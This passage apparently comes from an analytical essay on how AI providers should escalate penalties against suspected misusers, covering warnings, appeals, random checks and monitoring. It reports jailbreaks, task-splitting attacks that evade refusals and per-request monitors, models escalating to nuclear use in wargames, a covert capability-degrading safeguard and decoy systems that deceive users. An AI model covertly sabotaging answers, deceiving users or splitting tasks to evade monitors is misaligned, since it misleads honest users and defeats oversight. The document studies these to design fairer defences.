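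A floor works for severity because rating a harm too high usually just leads to some unnecessary caution. A floor on confidence would be unfair, because if reviewers could only raise *p*, their estimate that a user is malicious, no contract, explanation or appeal could ever clear that user. A ladder can use a floor for its ratings of harm, as long as new evidence can move *p* in either direction.

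The events that led Anthropic to publish the scale show what can happen when someone takes a drastic step before there is agreement on how severe a jailbreak is. In June 2026, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access to the model, and that the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off the model for everyone. The order lasted from 12 to 30 June.

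Anthropic's tests later showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5, so the jailbreak would probably rate at or near 0 on the draft scale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Officials also had to decide without those results. An emergency step can be justified on uncertain evidence if the possible harm is large enough, but whoever takes it should check the severity within hours or days. Every innocent user who loses access in the meantime adds to *C*.

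### Fixed rules and the model's judgement

A provider can build these thresholds into fixed rules, or it can have a language model read each case and recommend a step. Fixed rules are more consistent, since two users with the same flags get the same response, and an auditor can check this afterwards. But they account only for what their designers thought to include. A three-flag rule treats the nurse and the man with the mailbox alike, while a model that reads the conversations can detect that the man named his victim.

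Rules are also easier to predict and plan around than a model's judgement or the discretion in the companies' current policies. An honest security tester can find out what will get her suspended and avoid it, or apply for verified access before she starts. Strategic users can plan around rules more easily too.

Both methods can overreact. A fixed rule does so when applied to a case its designers didn't foresee, and it will repeat the mistake for everyone in that position, though similar appeals will soon reveal it. A model may overreact to a user's swearing, or to a suspicious phrase in an uploaded document, and then give a reasonable-sounding explanation. Its mistakes are more scattered and harder to notice.

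OpenAI combines rules and judgment in its most serious cases. Its investigators assess risk with structured criteria, but the company keeps its criteria for contacting the police flexible because a user planning an attack may never mention the target, the means and the time in one conversation. For ordinary enforcement, a provider could set limits with rules and let the model choose within them. One rule would set a minimum response to protect other people, such as always refusing to write ransomware. Another would set the harshest penalty the model may recommend, based on the severity of the violation and the strength of the evidence. The model could recommend a lighter penalty when the details justified it, but it would need a person's approval for a harsher one.

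### How readily language models escalate

The right amount of discretion to give a model depends partly on whether models tend to choose steps that are too severe. Most of the evidence on this comes from simulated wars, where the options also form a ladder.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions, and no model chose one. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Claude crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to back down.

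In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was passive and lost every time. Its median peak rose from 175 to 900, on a scale that ended at 1,000, when the game had a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test with many more cases. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked every version of each question five times. On the escalation questions, the models chose a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent of their answers, depending on the model, and chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent.

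The models were often inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, although some of the gap may reflect real differences in strategy. Sentences that stressed the threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by up to 8 percentage points. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

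Models don't escalate in every kind of contest. Payne also describes a 2025 study that he and Alloui-Cros ran with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or cheat. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against cheats, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it badly hurt their results. OpenAI's models could be too forgiving in one test and, under a deadline, extremely aggressive in another.

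These results are weak evidence that an AI agent would punish its users too harshly. A leader in a nuclear crisis faces a rival who may strike first, and in Payne's games one side always won, so a concession brought a player closer to losing. But an agent loses nothing by letting an angry user have the last word. Jensen and colleagues left out the option of asking for more information, which is often the best first response to an ambiguous request. They also had no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell from their rates whether the models escalated more than people would. The models in both studies are also older than the ones companies were using in December 2026.

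The findings on consistency apply more directly, because they concern whether a model answers the same question the same way each time. Before trusting a model with suspensions, a provider can test this by submitting the same case several times, rewording it, changing the user's nationality or profession, and adding a line saying that the decision is urgent. It can also check whether the model ever recommends a milder step after good behaviour, since none of Payne's models made a concession.

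Repeating the question can also reduce random errors. Suppose a model wrongly recommends a suspension in 20 percent of runs on a particular case. If the provider runs it five times and follows the majority, the chance of a wrongful suspension falls to about 6 percent. But the method makes a consistent bias worse: if the model gets the case wrong in 80 percent of runs, the majority will be wrong 94 percent of the time. In the nuclear benchmark, Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, so consistency isn't necessarily a sign of restraint.

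### Leaving room for a heavier penalty

Accurate thresholds can still produce a bad ladder if they all lead to the same penalty. The economist George Stigler explained why in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974). If minor assault carries the death penalty, as murder does, someone who has already committed the assault has no further reason to stop short of murder. A thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Stigler called the missing incentive marginal deterrence, the extra penalty that discourages someone from choosing the graver of two offences.

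Suppose a user can gain 25 from minor misuse, such as sending spam, or 30 from something much more harmful, such as stealing passwords. He has a 50 percent chance of getting caught either way, and he keeps his gains even if caught. He loses 40 if the provider closes his account. If both offences lead to closure, the expected penalty for each is 20. His expected net gain is then 5 from spam and 10 from stealing passwords, so he steals passwords. If the provider instead only suspends him for spam, and he loses 20 from a suspension, the expected penalty for spam falls to 10. His expected net gain from spam rises to 15, so he chooses the less harmful offence.

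The lighter penalty may also tempt people who would otherwise have done nothing wrong. *Hanged for a Sheep* (Friedman and Sjostrom, 1993) analyses whether the more serious crime should always bring the more severe punishment. For a provider, the answer depends on how many users are choosing between two kinds of misuse and how many are deciding whether to misuse the service at all. A provider that sees spammers moving on to password theft has more reason to keep a gap between the two penalties than one whose spammers only send spam.

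A fixed ladder weakens marginal deterrence in two ways. A user who knows that his next violation will close the account has a strong incentive to make it a valuable one. Counting strikes also penalises frequency more than severity. Stigler observed that the chance of being caught at least once rises with the number of offences, which gives criminals an incentive to commit a few large crimes instead of many small ones. If a provider catches 10 percent of violations, a user who makes ten small attempts has a 65 percent chance of at least one strike, while a user who makes one serious attempt has a 10 percent chance. If caught, each may receive the same first warning. Weighting violations by severity reduces both problems.

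Stigler also argued that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the gap in risk between breaking the law and obeying it. A security professional who expects to lose her account whatever she does has less reason to follow the rules. False positives therefore do harm that the simple version of *C* leaves out.

Few providers have many penalties heavier than closing an account, but they can also deter more serious misuse by working harder to detect it. Stigler likewise expected governments to pursue people more tenaciously for larger crimes. In the example, raising the chance of catching password theft from 50 to 80 percent raises the expected penalty from 20 to 32, which exceeds the user's potential gain of 30. This depends on account closure being a loss of 40 to him. If he has a spare account and closure is a loss of only 5, he comes out 25 ahead even if he is certain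 to be caught, so the provider has to stop him from getting the passwords in the first place.

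## Warnings, explanations, appeals and stepping back down

A penalty can deter only people who know about it, and a warning is the easiest way to tell them. A warning also explains the rule to users who broke it by mistake. It may also stop someone who knew the rule but thought nobody was checking, especially if it offers an acceptable way to get what they need. When OpenAI warns people, it gives them a reason and next steps, and sometimes a deadline for fixing the problem. It suggests that businesses building on its models screen content with its moderation tool, a practical step for a company with a few bad customers.

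A warning also helps a strategic user. If it arrives a minute after his fifth request, he can guess that the fifth request triggered it and the first four did not. If it names the rule, he knows which part of his story to change. The amount of detail a provider should put in its warnings therefore depends partly on how much good the warnings do.

### Warnings and explanations on social media

*Short of Suspension*, by Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, reports a field experiment on Twitter that measured the effect of a warning with no penalty attached. Starting in July 2020, the researchers found 5,754 recently created accounts that had posted hateful terms, and saved lists of their followers. Twitter suspended 59 of these accounts over the next two weeks. From the followers of 27 suspended users, the researchers picked 4,327 people who used hateful terms in at least 3 percent of their own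 tweets. They randomly assigned each person to receive one of six warnings or none. The warnings were public tweets telling the person that someone they followed had been suspended, and that the same could happen to them.

Over the following week, the hateful share of people's tweets was 0.7 percentage points lower among those who got a warning, a fall of about a tenth from the average of 7 percent. The researchers found no effect over a month.

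The most effective warning politely told people they had "every right to express yourself" before mentioning suspension. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings may reduce hate speech on Twitter, new study finds* (2021) puts its effect at 15 to 20 percent. Messages that stressed the cost of losing an account had effects too small to distinguish from zero. The differences between versions were also small enough to be chance, so the results are not a reliable guide to wording. Yildirim and his co-authors suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language, not by frightening them.

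The researchers sent the warnings from accounts they had set up, with about 100 followers each. An official warning might work better, or it might provoke a backlash that a stranger's tweet did not. The experiment also measured hateful language with a list of words, so a person who switched to insults that weren't on the list would have counted as improved. A provider has the same problem when flags fall after a warning, because users may have stopped asking for prohibited help or may have learned to avoid the classifier. Staff would have to read a sample of later conversations to find out which.

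Explanations may help for longer. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who were told why a post was removed were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots did about as well as those from people, which is encouraging for a provider that has to send millions. But moderators chose when to explain, and may have done so more often for users who already seemed willing to learn.

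### Copyright warnings

People who share pirated films and music are probably more calculating than people who post insults. Several countries tried to deter piracy with "graduated response" schemes, in which an internet provider or public agency sent a series of warnings before imposing a penalty. France's 2009 law, known as Hadopi after the agency that ran it, provided for two warnings before a case could go to court.

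The best evidence for the French law comes from Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*. They compared iTunes sales in France with sales in other European countries and found that, as the public became aware of the law, French song sales rose 22.5 percent and album sales rose 25 percent relative to those countries. The rise began before the agency had sent any warnings, so publicity about the law probably caused at least part of it.

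Arnold, Darmon and colleagues (2014) surveyed French internet users for *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* and found no substantial deterrent effect. People who knew more about the law and other sources of pirated material tended to move to channels the agency didn't monitor. In *Evaluating Graduated Response* (2014), the legal scholar Rebecca Giblin reviewed schemes in several countries and found little evidence that they reduced infringement.

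The sales study and the survey are compatible, since a law could persuade some casual pirates to buy music while the better informed kept pirating elsewhere. For an AI provider, this would mean that warnings work best on the least determined users. A determined user can take his request to another company's model, or to one he runs on his own computer, and the first provider would record the warning as a success.

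### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

If warnings teach strategic users how to avoid detection, a provider may prefer to restrict those users without telling them. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Users could see the model's fallback for cybersecurity and biology, but Anthropic used a hidden safeguard for requests about building frontier language models, such as work on large-scale training systems. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, the safety document published with the model. The safeguard would make Claude less effective by altering the prompt or the model's internal processing, and the user would see an ordinary reply. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

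Anthropic was worried about helping other developers build equally powerful systems without comparable safeguards. It had disclosed the policy on one page of a 319-page document, but a user could not tell whether the policy had affected any particular answer.

Researchers objected within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics thought a tool should either do what it was asked or make clear that it wouldn't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Making the safeguard visible answers Ball's objection but not Howard's.

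Anthropic apologised the day after the release and promised to make the safeguard visible. In a statement to developers, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can target requests more narrowly, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company now considered this "the wrong tradeoff".

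The original reasoning for hiding the safeguard had some merit, because a classifier that strategic users can probe needs a wider safety margin, which blocks more innocent requests. But a hidden false positive does much more damage than a visible one. Suppose an engineer loses five minutes to a visible block, because she goes straight to another tool. If she gets a deliberately weakened answer instead, she might spend three hours looking for a mistake in her own code. The hidden safeguard would then need to have 1/36 as many false positives to do the same total harm to innocent users. It also affects users who never trigger it, since anyone who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether the company intended it.

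Weakening a model while it works is also hard to do without side effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes of this measure caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of distress in the model, though the launched version did not increase signs of distress.

Under the revised policy, these requests get the same visible fallback in Anthropic's apps. Developers using the API get a refusal with a category, and can choose to have a weaker model answer instead. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

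Another advantage of visible fallback is that people can measure it. On the coding test Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those safeguards, scored 88 percent. Anthropic could report that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts had triggered a safety refusal and gone to the weaker model. If the fallback had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen only a slightly lower score.

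### Misleading suspected attackers

Some researchers would go further and mislead suspected attackers. They argue that a reply that looks promising but leads nowhere may keep an attacker busy for much longer than a plain refusal, after which the attacker can immediately reword the request.

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) describes such a defence, built from four AI agents. One stalls the suspected attacker with slow, vague replies, and another offers decoys that make him think he is about to succeed. A third records what he does, and the fourth coordinates the others. *CoopGuard* (Li, Liu et al., 2026), from an overlapping team, describes a similar system that keeps track of its earlier decoys, since contradictions might reveal the deception.

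In a test with 100 attack conversations, attacks succeeded 6 to 14 percent of the time under HoneyTrap, depending on the model, compared with 11 to 26 percent under the best alternative defence. HoneyTrap misled the attacker in more than half of the conversations, and its developers report that it made attackers use 19.8 times as much computing. But the test used old models such as GPT-4, and CoopGuard's results on newer models show a much smaller advantage. The table gives the share of multi-round attacks that succeeded.

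| Model | CoopGuard | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.0% | 6.8% |

In all three cases, the best alternative only told the model to put safety first or reminded it to be safe. On Gemini, the difference is well within the margin of error. So deception added little protection, and the main argument for it is that it wastes the attacker's time. That may not matter much to an attacker whose software sends the messages unattended. Deception also slows the provider's system, since HoneyTrap handled about a fifth fewer requests per second than GPT-4 alone. The main tests used prepared attacks, so they don't show what an attacker would do once he knew that some promising answers were false.

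The effect on honest users is the more serious problem. HoneyTrap's developers tested it on 100 harmless conversations about subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, and found that the answers were still good. CoopGuard lowered the completeness scores of ordinary answers by 0.8 points on each of the three models, for example from 8.36 to 7.56 on GPT-5. These are reasonable tests of ordinary use, but the honest users most likely to get a decoy are those whose work resembles misuse, rather than people asking for help with mathematics. In one demonstration, HoneyTrap put the probability of malice at 55 percent after a user asked a question that a historian could easily ask, about historical leaders whose impairments had affected major decisions.

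In the earlier example of a provider with 20,000 security professionals among its users, sending decoys to everyone with three flags in a row would waste the time of 216 malicious users but also mislead 541 innocent ones. A security tester who trusted a decoy might tell her client that a dangerous flaw was harmless. A nurse who got a deliberately vague answer about an overdose might not realise she needed to look elsewhere.

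Computer security has used decoys for decades, usually honeypots, which are fake systems that no honest person has any reason to enter. Anyone who breaks into one is therefore a reasonable suspect. Most people using a public AI service, by contrast, are honest, so a provider should not give false answers just because a classifier has flagged a user. The provider could still plant a fake password file inside its own network, where customers have no legitimate reason to look.

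### Telling users about a limit without revealing the trigger

A provider can be honest about a restriction without explaining exactly what triggered it. Anthropic's revised API does roughly this by returning a category with each refusal. A provider can use the same principle to decide how much to reveal at each step of the ladder.

| Information | Value to an honest user | Value to a strategic user | When to give it |
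|---|---|---|---|
| A limit applies | She knows the answer is incomplete | He knows this attempt failed | Immediately |
| Broad category, such as cybersecurity | She can clarify or apply for verified access | A rough idea of what to disguise | Immediately |
| A permitted alternative | She can carry on working | Very little | Immediately |
| The conversation and rule involved | She can answer the accusation | Which story failed | With a suspension or closure |
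| The exact trigger or classifier score | A slightly faster correction | A guide to avoiding the classifier | Only to reviewers |

On Tuesday, the agent could have told the man seeking access to his former girlfriend's mailbox that it would not open an account whose owner it couldn't confirm, and directed him to the recovery page again. It would not have mentioned that the provider had recognised the address from Monday. A real security tester would have received the same reply and could have asked her client to authorise the work through the provider. The man would have learned that his story had failed, but not that a new story would also fail as long as the address stayed the same.

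Withholding the trigger for a refusal slows a persistent user down, even though he can work it out from refusals alone. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success if he has to guess, and a 10 percent chance if the provider tells him what to change. He would need an average of 50 attempts if he guesses and 10 if he is told. If the provider restricts him after five attempts, his chance of having succeeded is about 10 percent without the explanation and 41 percent with it. If it never restricts him, he will probably succeed eventually either way. Withholding the trigger is therefore worthwhile mainly when the provider also limits repeated attempts.

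A provider could test how much a notice should reveal by randomly varying it. Some flagged users would learn only that a limit applied, while others would also get the category and an alternative. The provider could then compare how many users in each group finished legitimate work. Hired testers with harmful goals would receive the same notices, so the provider could count how many attempts they needed with each version. If the category helped honest users and barely helped the testers, the provider should include it. It would have to repeat the test when it changed the classifier, because the same category might reveal more about a narrower classifier.

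### Letting penalties expire

An agent can start stepping back down the ladder within the conversation. After refusing, it can calmly restate the limit once and repeat the legitimate alternative. If the user accepts the alternative, the agent should help with it properly, without demanding an apology or continually returning to the refused request. The agent can drop its stern tone immediately while keeping the restriction that protects someone else. If the man with the mailbox calms down and asks for help with a job application, the agent should help him, but this is no reason to unblock the mailbox.

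On the account, good behaviour is evidence too, and the previous section's numbers show how quickly it can change the estimate. Of the 757 users with three flags in a row, about 29 percent were malicious. The classifier passes 40 percent of malicious users' conversations without a flag, and 70 percent of professionals'. After three more conversations, all without flags, the group would contain

- malicious users: 216 × 0.4³ ≈ 14
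- innocent users: 540 × 0.7³ + 1 ≈ 186

The chance of misuse would then be about 7 percent. A fourth conversation without a flag would lower it to 4 percent, below the threshold for a warning in that example. A provider that never lets flags expire ignores the evidence from these unflagged conversations.

However, a strategic user can easily produce good behaviour by asking for four recipes, so conversations unrelated to the original problem should count for very little. A long period of ordinary use is harder to fake, and a provider can require a few weeks of it before lowering a user's risk estimate. Serious violations should take longer to expire than minor ones. After a prohibited weapons request, the provider may reasonably keep the restriction until a person has reviewed the case.

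When a warning expires, the provider can lift the restriction and stop counting the warning towards the next penalty, but keep it on record in case it later investigates something much worse. If old warnings kept counting, a user who misunderstood a rule in January could lose his account over another misunderstanding in November. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an expiry date for warnings on its help page, so an honest user can't tell whether an old one still counts. Anthropic's temporarily stricter filters for repeat violators are a better model because they expire.

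The Twitter results are another reason not to rely on an old warning. If a warning stops affecting behaviour within a month, keeping it on the account for a year adds little deterrence. After a new minor violation, the provider may do better to send a short reminder than to treat the old warning as proof that the user understood the rule and ignored it.

Providers can also restore access in stages. A user suspended for sending spam might get text replies back first and the email tool a month later. This limits the damage if the provider was wrong to trust him again, but it is only fair if the original decision was probably right. If an appeal shows that the user did nothing wrong, the provider should restore everything at once and stop counting the warning against him.

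### Appeals and wrongful bans

The harm done by a mistaken penalty depends heavily on how long the provider takes to correct it. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on complaints about bans, mentions a security researcher whose account OpenAI had closed for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had been reverse engineering, or taking a program apart to learn how it works, which is routine in security. Eleven days later, OpenAI apologised, restored the account and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering. The outlet tells the story in passing and doesn't name the researcher, so the details are uncertain. If they are right, the researcher was in effect suspended for 11 days without knowing whether the suspension would end.

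In the decision rule *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*), a slow appeal raises *C*. Suppose a suspension does 5 units of harm a day to an innocent user and prevents 100 units of harm from a malicious one. If the provider takes 11 days to correct a mistake, *C* is 55 and the chance of misuse must exceed 35 percent to justify the suspension. If the provider takes two days, *C* is 10 and the threshold falls to 9 percent. Quick appeals therefore help both the people suspended by mistake and a provider that wants to act early on uncertain evidence.

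That calculation assumes everyone wrongly suspended appeals, and many won't. If a provider closes 1,000 accounts and 50 of the closures are mistakes, perhaps 30 of those users appeal and reviewers restore 27. The provider might conclude it gets 2.7 percent of closures wrong, when the true figure is 5 percent. It can get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of closures, including ones nobody appealed.

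People also need to be able to find the appeal process. Anthropic lets banned users log in to reach the form, and members of an organisation it has paused can request a review from the same screen. Anthropic warns, however, that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch. OpenAI puts an appeal link in the notification email and offers another route to people who can't access it. The other route matters because some users in the Chinese report complained on social media that their accounts had vanished without any email. OpenAI had not commented on those complaints.

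Withholding the trigger is also hardest to defend when a user appeals. OpenAI asks people to describe the relevant activity and explain why the decision was wrong. Someone who knows only that the reason was "Cyber Abuse" has to guess which of several hundred conversations to explain. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for security jobs blames the ban on pasting candidates' résumés into ChatGPT. The candidates test defences by attacking them, so their résumés may well have contained terms used to describe attacks. OpenAI rejected the appeal with a standard message and refused to consider another. The recruiter's account is unconfirmed, and OpenAI may have found something else. But if the recruiter is right, a notice identifying the conversation could have led to a short reply that OpenAI could check.

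A provider should therefore reveal more when the penalty is heavier. For a suspension or closure, it can give the date of the conversation, the rule it applied and a plain description of the conduct, while withholding the classifier's score. Strategic users could appeal just to get these details, but they would lose an account and some time with each attempt. Reviewers can also ask for evidence that is hard to invent, such as confirmation from a client, and should be slower to accept a story that merely fits the rule.

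A successful appeal should also change how the provider handles later flags. In another forum post, *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, a tester with 12 years' experience describes getting a first warning lifted on appeal after explaining the work. A second warning followed, and OpenAI upheld it. The tester claims to have worked only on authorised systems and didn't know what had triggered the second warning. OpenAI may have had good grounds for that decision. Still, if a reviewer accepts that someone does legitimate security work, the provider can offer verified access for that work or record the explanation where the next reviewer will see it. Otherwise the same classifier will probably flag the same person again.

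## Users who stay below the thresholds or spread a task out

Expiry dates are fair to honest users, but they also give a patient user a timetable. Suppose a provider closes an account after three strikes, and each strike lapses after 30 days. A user who knows this can fail twice a month and keep his account, which gives him 24 attempts a year. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, his chance of at least one success in the year is

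1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71 percent.

The provider's records will show an account that never got a third strike.

Now suppose the provider closes the account with 30 percent probability after any failed attempt. The user reaches his next attempt only if the last one failed and his account survived, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. His chance of ever succeeding is

0.05 × (1 + 0.665 + 0.665² + …) = 0.05 ÷ 0.335 ≈ 15 percent.

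He can no longer plan to stop one strike short, because he may lose the account after any failure. The figure holds only if he doesn't open another account. If he went through eight accounts, his chance would be back up to 73 percent.

A provider could get a similar result without randomness by letting strikes last a year. The user would then have two safe attempts and a 10 percent chance that one of them succeeds. But both rules are hard on honest users, such as a security tester whose work sets off one false flag a month. She never comes close to losing her account if strikes lapse after 30 days, whereas she loses it in the third month if they last a year. Under random closure, she has a 99 percent chance of losing it within the year.

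### Random checks

The provider can avoid much of this harm by randomising the review instead of the penalty. A reviewer reads the conversation after a random 30 percent of flags, and the provider closes the account only if the reviewer confirms the misuse. If reviewers confirm 90 percent of real misuse and 2 percent of false flags, the patient user's chance of success is 16 percent, almost as low as before, while the tester's chance of losing her account within a year drops to 7 percent. That is still high for someone who has done nothing wrong, but the provider can lower it by having the first reviewer record what her work involves.

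Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game. An inspector has too few inspections to cover every period, and the other side gains from breaking a rule whenever nobody is looking. Any schedule the other side can predict will fail, so the inspector has to randomise.

Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows how a violator can gain by waiting. In a small case, the inspector has one inspection to use over two days. The violator gains 1 if he breaks the rule on a day without an inspection and loses 1 if he breaks it on a day with one. He can see whether the inspector came on the first day. If the inspector chooses the day by tossing a coin, breaking the rule on the first day gains the violator nothing on average. He should wait, for an average gain of 1/2, because half the time the inspection will be over by the second day and he can break the rule safely.

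The inspector does better by inspecting on the first day with a probability of only 1/3. The violator's average gain is then 1/3 whether he strikes at once or waits. The inspector holds back more often than not because an inspection that may still come continues to deter. In general, an inspector with *m* inspections left for *n* periods should inspect now with probability

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) ÷ s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) × b^(m − i), summed from i = 0 to m.

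Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*, and *b* is the penalty for getting caught, as a multiple of the gain from getting away with it.

The formula doesn't include how many violations the other side has planned or how much each is worth. One of von Stengel's examples is the theft of nuclear material in small amounts, where the thief gains the most from the last piece needed for a bomb. The inspector can follow the same schedule without knowing how much is already missing. A provider similarly doesn't know which of its unreviewed conversations were misuse.

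In von Stengel's model, if the inspector openly commits to the random schedule, the other side obeys the rule as long as any inspections remain, and the inspector does better than without the commitment. A provider can therefore announce that it reviews accounts at random, and roughly how often, as long as it doesn't reveal when it has used up its reviews. But in the model, an inspection always detects a violation that happens at the same time, and the game ends when the violator is caught. In practice, reviewers of AI conversations miss things, and a banned user may come back.

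A field experiment on drunk driving supports the idea. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned police stations in Rajasthan, India, to keep a checkpoint at the best location or rotate it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17 percent and night deaths by 25 percent, while fixed ones had no significant effect, because drivers learned where the police were and adjusted. These effects covered a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it, according to the trial's registry entry, Banerjee's *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2017). According to the researchers' model, the best policy would put half the checks on roads where drunk driving was initially less common.

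If a provider reviews only the accounts with the highest risk scores, strategic users can learn what conduct attracts a review and avoid it. Some reviews should therefore go to accounts below the threshold.

Most of the people behind those accounts are innocent, so mistakes are a serious problem. Suppose a provider reviews 10,000 accounts at random and 10 of them belong to malicious users. With the error rates above, reviewers would correctly identify 9 of the malicious users and mistake about 200 innocent users for malicious ones. If a second reviewer had to agree, and the two made their mistakes independently, those numbers would fall to about 8 and 4. A provider should therefore never close an account based on one random review.

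Random checks can also be unfair, since two users may break the same rule and only one loses an account. Tax audits and ticket inspections work this way, and most people put up with them. The unfairness is easier to accept if chance decides only whom the provider checks, and everyone caught gets a penalty that fits the violation.

Another objection is that honest users would no longer know clearly where they stand. The provider can publish the rules, the penalties and the existence of random checks, and keep only the timing of the checks secret. It should also select accounts with a recorded random procedure, so that an auditor can confirm that staff didn't choose people by name or nationality.

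### Tasks that look harmless in parts

Some users split a harmful task into requests that are each ordinary, then put the answers together themselves. A random check does little good in these cases, because the reviewer may open a conversation and find nothing wrong with it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites a report on people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment. Many honest applicants ask for help with a cover letter or an interview question, so none of these requests would justify even a warning, and a strike count would stay at zero.

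Attackers have done the same with more serious crimes. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign against 30 targets around the world in which the attackers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

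Splitting up a harmful task doesn't always help an attacker. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared the same harmful tasks in three forms, in 1,080 runs across nine models. Attempts succeeded 18.7 percent of the time when the whole task was in one message, 26 percent when it was split into parts within one conversation, and 37.4 percent when each part had its own conversation. But splitting made no meaningful difference for two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. The study covered only two kinds of harm and counted an attempt as a success if it produced half of what the task required, so the 37.4 percent figure doesn't measure how often attacks would work in practice.

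### The 2025 benchmark on covert adversaries

To measure how much splitting a task helps an attacker, researchers need questions that the attacker couldn't answer some easier way, such as by asking a weak model without safeguards. For the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues therefore looked for questions that weak models got wrong, that carefully trained models refused, and that strong models could answer when they didn't refuse. Most of the 4,800 candidates failed one of these tests, and the researchers ended up with 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and some more on cybersecurity.

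The table gives the share of the biology questions that the attacker got right for four of the seven target models.

| Target model | Asked directly | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% |

Splitting helped most against the models that refused most. The lowest scores in the middle column are below what guessing would achieve because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. A fairer baseline is the weak model working alone, which did about as well as guessing. Measured against that, the strong models contributed less than the jump from 1.3 to 50.6 percent suggests. Splitting made results worse on questions that a model would answer anyway, which suggests that the gain came from avoiding refusals and not from the extra computation.

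Fifty questions are a small sample, and choosing the right option is much easier than doing laboratory work. The answers counted as correct are those that several strong models agreed on, and some could be wrong. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that refusals leak information when a task is split into pieces, but weaker evidence of how much real harm results.

The researchers then measured how well a monitor could detect the split requests. They used AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. A standard classifier that judged each request separately scored 0.60 on split tasks and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.76 and 0.89.

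Stateful monitoring, which judges a request together with the same user's earlier ones, recovered some of the lost detection accuracy. For each user, the monitor kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests, however old, and had a language model read them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a larger model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained classifier. Much of the benefit thus depended on the model being capable enough to see how the requests fitted together. False positives still rose sharply for every classifier tested when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's activity. A provider could reasonably use a monitor like this to choose accounts for review, but shouldn't let it close them.

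### Running risk scores

The simplest kind of memory is a number. Each suspicious request adds to a user's risk score, and the score shrinks over time:

new score = old score × decay factor + suspicion of the latest request.

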